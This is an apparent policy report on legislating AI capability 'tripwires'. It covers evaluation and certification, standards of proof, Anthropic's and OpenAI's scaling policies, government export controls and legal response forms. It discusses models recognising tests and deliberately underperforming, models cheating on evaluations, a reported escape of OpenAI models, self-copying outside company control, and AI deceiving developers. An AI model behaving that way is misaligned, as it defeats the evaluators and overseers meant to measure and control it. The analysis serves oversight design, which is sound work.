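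Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. METR acknowledges that companies have given it access and tokens (effectively, free use of their models). An auditor that needs a company's goodwill for its next study has a reason to be lenient in the current one. The July version of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would require independent audits of large developers, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Mandatory audits help only if the law also sets their terms. It should give companies no veto and ensure that the certifier receives the unredacted version of the audit.

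Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal things that nobody thought to test. The FRONTIER Act's incident definition is one attempt to collect such reports, but companies can only report what they notice. Whistleblowers know what their own teams are doing, but they risk their careers by saying so. A certifier can also question staff without waiting for a whistleblower to come forward. METR interviewed employees for its Anthropic study, and its industry-wide study included a survey of 349 technical staff and managers. An agency with a legal right to question staff in private could learn much of what a whistleblower would tell it.

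Three kinds of model are especially hard to monitor.

| Source | Models used only inside a company | Openly released models | Models built abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | Best coverage | Cover the original but not other people's modifications | Available only if the foreign developer shares them |
| Government institute | Needs consent or a legal power | Can test without permission | Can test what it can download or buy |
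| Independent audit | Whatever the contract allows | Can test without permission | Rarely gets inside access |
| Incident reports | Only what the company notices | Harm may be hard to trace to a model | Only what becomes public |
| Whistleblowers | Often the only unofficial source | Add little | Few will contact a foreign government |

Open models are easy to test, but a good result doesn't last because anyone can retrain them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers who have the weights are in essentially the same position as the evaluators. The certifier should therefore test versions that its own staff have tried to make more dangerous.

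For closed models built abroad, a government may have to rely on the institute in the developer's country. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that institutes would need to recognise one another's results. Without cooperation, governments can track chip sales, customs records, satellite images and electricity use. Those methods may locate a large training run, but they can't show what the resulting model can do.

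### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is meant to monitor a single danger, AI that does AI research. Its sponsors are George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. The four-page bill would give new duties to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI.

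The director would have to assess trends in AI capabilities, including the ability to do AI research autonomously. The bill would also change the memorandums of understanding under which the government tests models before release. The director could sign one with a leading developer only if the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped develop the model. The bill gives three examples of what the director might request: a measure the company keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much AI was used without human review, and the method behind that estimate. Each evaluation would also have to test whether the model could do AI research by itself.

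Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next product. When it brings the product to CAISI, the director could ask how much of the work the model did. This is the bill's best feature, because it gives the government some information about internal models through the products they help to build. But the government learns nothing if the company never offers anything for testing.

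The bill's main weakness is that it binds the director but not the developers. A company that wanted to keep its figures private could refuse to sign a memorandum, and CAISI would then lose the safety test as well as the figures. The bill also sets no trigger level and no response, and it doesn't require the director to publish anything or report to Congress.

In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides cites the July escape as a reason for the bill and says no federal agency had advance visibility into the escape. The bill probably wouldn't have helped, since it doesn't require incident reporting.

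It could still become the monitoring part of a tripwire law. Lawmakers would have to require every covered developer to file the same figures, perhaps quarterly, whether or not the developer wanted a test. They would also have to define the figures so that the director could compare companies, and add a trigger level and a response.

### Why a low score may mislead

A model can score badly because the testers didn't bring out its full ability, as happened when GPT-4 Turbo was first tested on software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may pick up a missing skill from material it reads during a task. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous job might therefore manage the whole job in practice.

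A model can also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Suppose a model can do 80% of the tasks in a test, but recognises 60% of the tasks as tests and fails those on purpose. If it recognises easy and hard tasks equally often, it will score 32%. Evaluators who knew which tasks it had recognised would see a success rate of zero on those and 80% on the rest, and would know that something was wrong.

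Evaluators can check whether a model is deliberately underperforming by reading what it writes while it works. For METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating. This method works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is actually doing. Evaluators can also train the model on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for it to hide what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws, but not for abilities beyond those of any human, because nobody has examples to train the model on.

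Before accepting that a developer has not crossed a tripwire, a certifier should therefore require:

- tests of the developer's most capable model, released or not, by people who may retrain it and give it better tools;
- a record of how the scores changed as testers put in more effort, because a score that is still rising is not a maximum;
- a check for signs that the model recognised the tests or held back;
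- the developer's signed answers to questions about anything that could make the results misleading, with penalties for false answers;
- evidence from outside the tests, such as incident logs, staff interviews and internal measures of research speed.

Companies have already supplied some of this information voluntarily. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 increased METR's confidence in the results. Anthropic gave the reviewers of its February report some results from its internal monitoring for faster research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

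Some tripwires also require the certifier to look beyond any single model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two Anthropic documents from November 2026. In a stock-market filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. In a technical report dated a day earlier, it said that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the filing covered the whole company and the report covered one model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, which suits a tripwire for automated research better than model-by-model testing.

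A finding that a tripwire has not been crossed should expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, because at the current pace time horizons grow by almost 80% in that time.

### Who should certify

Measuring, certifying and recommending law are separate jobs. An evaluator might report a range of estimates, as METR did for Anthropic's speed-up. The certifier decides whether that range satisfies the statute. The advisers who recommend law then propose a response, and they must consider jobs, trade and civil liberties as well as AI. Evaluators who know that their estimate alone will halt a company may be tempted to distort it. A certifier that also recommends the response may refuse to certify a crossing because it dislikes the consequences. Splitting the jobs takes some extra time, but the certifier can limit the delay by having its staff watch the tests.

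The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Certifier | Speed | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Days | Very low | Complete |
| A national agency | Weeks, with enough staff and a deadline | Independent of the company but open to political pressure | Whatever the law provides |
| A group of national institutes | Months, because they have to agree | High, unless one government can block a finding | Uneven, and best for the developer's home institute |
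| An expert panel | Weeks or months | Depends on members' ties to the industry | Only what others pass on |

A developer's speed in detecting a crossing helps little if it is slow to admit one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July 2026. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold. A developer can also have an incentive to announce a crossing, since a company selling shares may benefit from telling investors that its research is speeding up. Internal checks don't resolve these problems. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

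A national agency is probably the best body to certify that a tripwire has been crossed, within constitutional limits on who may hold that power. It can act alone, and the law can give it the access it needs. But it may be reluctant to make an unwelcome finding, because ministers object or because it fears that companies will stop cooperating. An expert panel could counter this reluctance. The EU's scientific panel can already alert regulators to dangerous models. A panel with stronger powers could require the agency to publish a reasoned finding within 30 days, and the lightest response would start automatically if the agency missed the deadline.

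A group of national institutes needs a voting rule. Suppose five institutes test a model, each with an 80% chance of recognising a real crossing and a 5% chance of declaring a false one, and their errors are independent. If one vote is enough, they will almost never miss a crossing but will raise a false alarm 23% of the time. If they need a majority, they will catch 94% of crossings and raise a false alarm about 0.1% of the time. If they have to be unanimous, they will catch only 33% of crossings. A majority rule does much the best in this calculation, which overstates its accuracy because the institutes' errors would not really be independent. The institutes would share tests and evidence, and four of them might depend on what the developer's home institute chose to pass on.

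### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The best-known proposal for letting such a group decide whether a tripwire has been crossed is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Otto (2024) presented it for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*. At least the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The treaty doesn't define "too close". Otto wanted national AI safety institutes to decide that, because they know how to test models and are independent of the companies.

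A reader called harfe complained that the article promised a solution but left its crucial details for the institutes to work out. Otto replied that he was only outlining a solution and that others would have to fill in a lot, including "the crucial question of when to pause".

The criticism is largely right. Legislatures often leave technical questions to experts, and a treaty that set a numerical threshold in 2024 would already need replacing. But "too close to loss of control" also involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and expertise in testing doesn't give an institute the authority to make that judgement. Without an agreed condition, institutes under pressure from governments and companies could postpone a finding indefinitely.

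The 2025 paper by Scholefield and colleagues, who include a second author from the Observatory, fills in some of the design. The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it. They would test models above the threshold during development, with access to the models' inner workings. To continue, developers would have to convince the institutes that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk. Otherwise, governments would have to make them pause. The design still does not define "unacceptable".

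The paper also reports two difficulties with relying on the institutes. China had no official national institute when it was written, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The UK institute had stated that evaluations could not yet certify that a system was safe, but the treaty would require it to do something close to that.

### How sure the certifier must be

The false-alarm formula in the previous section implies that acting is worthwhile when the probability of a crossing exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the loss from a false alarm and *H* is the loss that acting would avert. A standard of proof therefore implies a view about *C* and *H*. The percentages in the table are illustrative, except for 50%.

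| Standard | Probability needed | Who bears the burden | Makes sense when *H* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crossing cannot be ruled out | 5% | The developer, who must rule it out | 19 times *C* |
| A crossing is plausible | 20% | The certifier first, then the developer must rebut | 4 times *C* |
| A crossing is more likely than not | 50% | The certifier | *C* |
| The evidence is clear and convincing | 75% | The certifier | One third of *C* |

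The choice of standard can decide the result. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If the law set the tripwire at two, a certifier who accepted the company's estimate would find no crossing under "more likely than not" but would find one under either of the two lower standards.

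A statute can also apply different standards to different parts of one condition. Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, but the doubling need only be "plausibly attributable" to AI. The lower standard for the cause is sensible because it is harder to prove what caused a speedup than to measure it.

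Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues note that Luca Righetti assumes governments will have to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. Righetti advises designing tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would ideally have developers explain how a system reaches its conclusions, but they admit that nobody can do this yet.

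If the government bears the burden of proof, missing evidence helps the developer, which controls most of the evidence. Placing the burden on the developer instead can make the standard impossible to meet. Otto suggested that developers show a risk of losing control below, say, 0.002% a year, a level he took from nuclear reactors. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 150,000 years of operation without a failure. Reactor engineers can estimate such small risks by combining the known failure rates of parts, but AI developers have nothing comparable. Tests can also never rule out a hidden ability, so a literal reading of "cannot be ruled out" would mean that every advanced model had crossed every tripwire.

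Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying what evidence is required to rule out a crossing, in a list like the one above. They can also set the standard of proof according to the response. Extra testing and stronger security cost relatively little, so they should apply unless the developer rules out a crossing. Before an order to stop training, the certifier should have to show that a crossing is more likely than not, unless the developer has withheld evidence.

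### Replacing tests and revising tripwires

Even very hard tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have also saturated, and rud.is finds that the company still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

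FrontierMath's top tier lasted 14 months. If a replacement takes a year to build, the certifier has to commission it almost as soon as the current test comes into use. Evaluators should then run both tests on the same models for a while. If a model that scores 90% on the old test scores 35% on the new one, and other models fit the pattern, a tripwire at 90% on the old test becomes one at 35% on the new one. Without this overlap, the tripwire's level would be open to dispute again with every new test.

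If a limit evaluation saturates before its replacement is ready, the tripwire should count as crossed. If a test that takes little effort to run does so, evaluators only need a harder one.

A new test can also change what evaluators measure. Newsroom America explains that METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, on which models are weaker. If a certifier switched entirely to open-ended tasks, the tripwire would become harder to cross even if the law stayed the same. The certifier should report results on open-ended tasks separately from results on other tasks.

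Lawmakers will sometimes have good reasons to raise a tripwire, such as better defences or evidence that they set it too low. But people are most likely to think of these reasons when a model is about to cross it. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons between its risk reports of February and August 2026. To judge whether such a change is a correction or a retreat, outsiders need to see the latest models assessed under both the old and new wordings, so a statute should require the certifier to publish both results.

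A waiting period gives further protection. Changes that make a tripwire easier to cross could take effect at once, while changes that make it harder to cross would take effect after six months and lapse if a model crossed the old line in the meantime. At the current pace, time horizons roughly triple in six months, so a developer whose best model had already passed about 10 hours would cross a 31-hour tripwire before lawmakers could raise it. The drawback is that developers would sometimes trigger a response by crossing a tripwire that everyone agrees is too low. That is tolerable if the response is extra testing, but much less so if it is a halt. For a halt, the statute could let the legislature shorten the wait by a recorded vote after seeing the certifier's results under both the old and new wordings.

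## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds

Voluntary company policies are the main test of AI tripwires so far. Since 2025, the leading companies have repeatedly found models at or near their own thresholds. They added extra safeguards to their products when their policies called for them, usually before they were sure the safeguards were necessary. But Anthropic rewrote its rule before reaching a threshold that might have required a halt.

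### Safeguards added as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The threshold for these safeguards was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks related to weapons, including some about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found Opus 4 different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards were necessary, so it switched them on, kept testing and reserved the right to switch them off again. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable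 model released alongside Opus 4, stayed under the lower standard.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are AI models that read conversations as they happen and block help with weapons (at first, only biological ones). Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and gave vetted users exemptions. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. The weights are very large files, so the limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

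The safeguards were ready on the day of release because Anthropic had seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve on weapons-related tasks and decided to protect its next, most advanced model even if tests had not shown that this was necessary. In effect, it had set an informal tripwire one model earlier. It also helped that the company expected only a moderate increase in computing costs and could still sell the model.

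OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it met the definition. In February 2026 it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, without definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. OpenAI released both with additional safeguards. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone they designate, decides.

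Google DeepMind sets alerts below its "critical capability levels" to leave time to prepare. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but sped up work on safeguards because a later version might reach that level within months.

In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the company acted because it could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed, the lowest standard of proof in the previous section. Companies evidently accept that standard when they can meet the requirement and still release the product. A law could therefore set a low standard for requirements that still allow release, without asking for much more than the companies already do.

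But a safeguard can stop working after a company has switched it on. When Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, it also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is. A tripwire law should require inspections of the safeguards as well as tests of the model.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version as of 2 December 2026, includes a log of the changes. The changes below affected its tripwires most.

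| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | At the levels first considered, the ability did not justify ASL-3 |
| October 2024 | Full tests could be up to six months apart instead of three | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough testing |
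| March 2025 | The company no longer promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Jailbreaks available to many users were a likelier danger than theft by a few employees |
| February 2026 | The company dropped its promise to keep risks acceptable whatever its rivals did | If one company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace |
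| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement |

Some of these changes were sensible. Anthropic found that it could not meet some of its own requirements, such as a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the threshold, and admitted that its methods could not confidently predict such a buffer. A legislature that writes a buffer into law could have the same trouble. Anthropic also tightened some rules. In April 2026, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews.

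The timing of other changes invites suspicion. Anthropic weakened its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared the day news of the ASL-3 decision got out.

The most important change was to Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this commitment. On 10 February 2026, the company found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the commitment. METR accepted the first risk report's conclusion about automated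 research under the new policy, but not the report's argument for it.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It thinks that, at the threshold for automated research, the industry should be able to make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most capable states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

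### If rivals do not match the safeguards

Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, it loses its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can make a strong case that its own models are safe. Anthropic would then delay until its safeguards were at least as good as those competitors' safeguards.

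Both conditions are hard to meet. If Anthropic had four competitors, all of them actually safe, and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one, it would have the evidence for all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4). Competitors keeping their safety work secret would lower that chance further. When the evidence is missing, Anthropic may continue. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to.

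OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar escape clause. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) found that the framework lets the chief executive deploy models with more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers have done so. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) criticises Anthropic's proposal that a company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. Mengesha likes the idea of making commitments depend openly on what others do, but objects that this condition only ever relaxes them.

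Anthropic is probably right that one company's pause would do little if the others raced ahead. But if every company reserves the right to follow the least careful one, that company gains influence, and each company judges for itself whether its rivals have been careless. This is the best argument for putting the tripwire in law, because a law would bind the rivals too. Anthropic agrees in principle, and its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their models and whether the justification is good enough.

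### Crossing the threshold for automated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research because of an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress. The threshold would also be met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic's policy gives an example of what doubling the pace means. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, their combined gain is a factor of nine. Doubling the pace means making two years of these gains in one year, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Readers could have taken an earlier wording to require only that researchers become twice as productive, a much lower bar, so the company clarified it in April.

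The July revision mattered more. Under it, the threshold is crossed only if AI progress becomes faster than before. For example, a stall in the growth of computing power might halve the pace of progress, and AI systems doing research might then restore it. AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be crossed because progress would be no faster than before the stall. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is a fair point about runaway growth, but the rule can leave a large contribution from AI uncounted. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR thought the company's models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold.

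Anthropic disclosed the crossing in a filing for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. In a filing on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it said that it had met the threshold.

The company did not announce a pause. Its plan at this threshold is to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will also pursue ambitious security research, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies and improve its own search for jailbreaks. It had started the security research by April. In the filing, the company says only that it is evaluating the implications and will report further.

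It isn't clear that the crossing requires an outside review. Anthropic must commission one when it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a *model* that has crossed the threshold, but its finding was about the company as a whole. A legislature could avoid this by attaching duties to the developer as soon as the certifier makes a finding, even if no one can tie it to a particular model.

Anthropic made its biggest sacrifice for safety when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. No threshold triggered that decision, because none of the four in its current policy concerns cyberattacks. Companies can act responsibly without a tripwire, so a record of responsible decisions doesn't prove that the tripwires caused them.

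### What the policies require

Coggins and colleagues examined what OpenAI's framework commits the company to, as opposed to what it appears to promise. They compared the dangers it covers with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which are based on more than 1,600 risks from the research literature. They then graded its clauses by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action.

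The framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories but requires it in none. The chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, controls its resources, and may reject its advice or decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The study also concludes that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm, because it removed that level without attaching any safeguards to it. OpenAI had earlier released its o1 model after rating it Medium for biological and chemical threats.

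Some of these findings are weaker than they seem. The researchers treat the framework as "nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no voluntary policy could impose any requirements. Covering only three of 24 categories may be reasonable, since tripwires suit only a few dangers. Removing a level that had no practical effect is a weak form of encouragement. The finding about the chief executive is much more serious because, even if the company is sincere, a tripwire that the regulated party can override is only advisory, however precise its trigger condition.

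Mengesha compares AI policies with arrangements for nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure, and argues that companies have concentrated on preventing disasters and neglected how they would respond together if prevention failed. He says the policies firmly commit companies to withholding models that lack the required safeguards. That conflicts with what Coggins and colleagues found at OpenAI, and is no longer true of Anthropic.

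One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. People have not agreed on how dangerous that is or who should act. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models raised similar questions.

Mengesha also cites experiments with climate games, in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a catastrophe. When the players don't know where the threshold lies, they stop contributing, even if they all want to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will pay enough. AI companies have the same problem if they don't know what their rivals would do after a threshold is crossed.

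He proposes a Scenario Response Registry as a remedy. A public authority would publish scenarios, and companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each register what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check these responses for gaps and conflicts. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

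The paper offers an argument and a design but no trial, so we don't know whether companies would file honest plans. Mengesha expects them to resist, because vagueness leaves them room to bargain. But the registry would be useful even if many of the plans were poor. If three companies each planned to wait for another to stop first, a regulator could learn this before a crisis.

### Conditions people might have written in 2020

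Some AI safety advocates think the industry has already passed the point at which it should have stopped. They propose *retroactive if-then commitments*, under which companies would ask what conditions for pausing people would have written a few years ago and act as if they had promised to follow them. Someone in 2020 might well have said that developers should pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. On this view, companies should pause until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and the companies have put them in place. The advocates don't think it matters much if a model only nearly met a condition, because companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

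The argument is a good test of whether people change their thresholds whenever AI reaches them. But nobody signed these commitments in 2020, and anyone who writes them now knows which conditions models have met, so they can easily pick those and forget the others. Some old conditions were also poor indicators. For instance, deception in a contrived test may show much less danger than people would have assumed in 2020.

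Anthropic wrote a rule on self-copying models in 2023 and softened it a year later because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level it had specified, justified stronger safeguards. Because the rule and the change are on record, outsiders can argue about whether the company had learned something or grown used to the danger. They can't do that with an imagined commitment from 2020. The proposal to pause until researchers agree also gives no way to tell when they have agreed enough.

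### Acting without a tripwire

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models without any agreed threshold. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which belong to the same class as Mythos Preview. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm called extending export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

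An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

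Anthropic disabled both models because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). About two weeks later, Commerce allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* called export controls a "blunt tool". On 30 June, after 18 days, the department withdrew all the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

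The government showed that it can act within days when it already has the legal power. It also lifted the restriction quickly, limiting the harm if the alarm was false. But nearly every part of a tripwire was missing. The reported trigger was a claim by another company, which may have been a competitor. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The condition for lifting the restriction was stronger government systems, but there was no public test for whether it had been met.

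A tripwire for hacking ability could have defined in advance what kind of jailbreak mattered, who had to confirm it and which uses would stop. It might have let American hospitals and banks keep using the models to find flaws in their own systems, while blocking dangerous requests from everyone. Export law gave officials little to work with besides a user's nationality, which is a poor indicator of intent.

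### Being ready to respond

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to find such gaps beforehand. They ask, for example, what a government would do today if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers. Someone would have to detect the copy, one agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the cloud provider shut it down. A government can check for these capabilities without forecasting when such an event will happen.

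Their method starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to get eight combinations. They then ask whether each government capability would apply to a scenario, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. Finally, they rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

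A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios with tolerable side effects, while another might want only those that could stop a crisis outright. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Under the rule that counted only decisive measures, mobilising institutions dropped to 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed models ranked first with 32%.

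These figures are very weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. A random sample of 13 would have only a one-in-five chance of including the most useful capability. The team presents the numbers as illustrations and does not claim that its scenarios are representative.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the pilot team judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. If a response does need all 12, and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the response has only a 28% chance of succeeding (0.9^12). Most of the capabilities would also need preparation to be usable in time. A legislature could run this exercise for each response in its tripwire law and assign every missing power to a named agency before the law takes effect.

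## Linking a tripwire to legislation

A finding that a developer has crossed a tripwire has no legal effect unless a law attaches a response to it. Lawmakers can do this in five main ways, which differ in who still has to agree before the response takes effect.

### Five legal forms

| Form | What happens | Who still has to agree | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger law | Rules written earlier take effect | Nobody | The condition is clear and the response is cheap |
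| Power after a finding | An official may issue an order | The official | The response is urgent and has to fit the case |
| Expedited vote | Congress votes on a prepared bill by a deadline | Both chambers and the president | The response involves a large political choice |
| Duty to report or propose | An official sends Congress a report or a draft law | Both chambers and the president, with no deadline | Nobody yet knows what the response should be |
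| Standing ban | The activity stays illegal until a new law allows it | Both chambers and the president, to lift the ban | Even one miss could be irreversible |

A trigger law is the fastest form and the least flexible. It works for responses that lawmakers can write out in full beforehand, such as monthly testing. Skladany adds that companies could plan ahead under such a law, because they would know which rules each advance would bring. But he expects legislators to keep amending the rules, so companies could not rely on them completely.

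A power that an official uses after a formal finding can fit the case better than a rule written in advance. If a company can fix a flaw in a week, the official can suspend one model for a week, whereas a rule written three years earlier might stop everything the company sells. But if the law only allows the official to act, the official can decline. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that people can sue an agency for inaction only over a specific step that the law requires. A tripwire law should therefore require the finding by a fixed date, even if it lets the official choose what to order.

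Congress has used expedited votes for trade agreements since the 1970s, and has also used them for closing military bases. Members have a deadline and cannot amend the proposal. An expedited vote suits a measure such as a long halt to AI training, which would be expensive and probably could not last without political support.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, contains a duty to propose. The Energy Department would test advanced systems, and Congress would receive a detailed plan for overseeing them within 360 days. According to the text on congress.wiki, the plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing based on the test results. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, published by MIRI, where Barnett works, praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously and notes that it even allows for nationalisation.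 A date triggers this duty, rather than the crossing of a tripwire. At the current pace, time horizons would grow almost tenfold in 360 days, so a duty like this has to start long before anyone needs the law.

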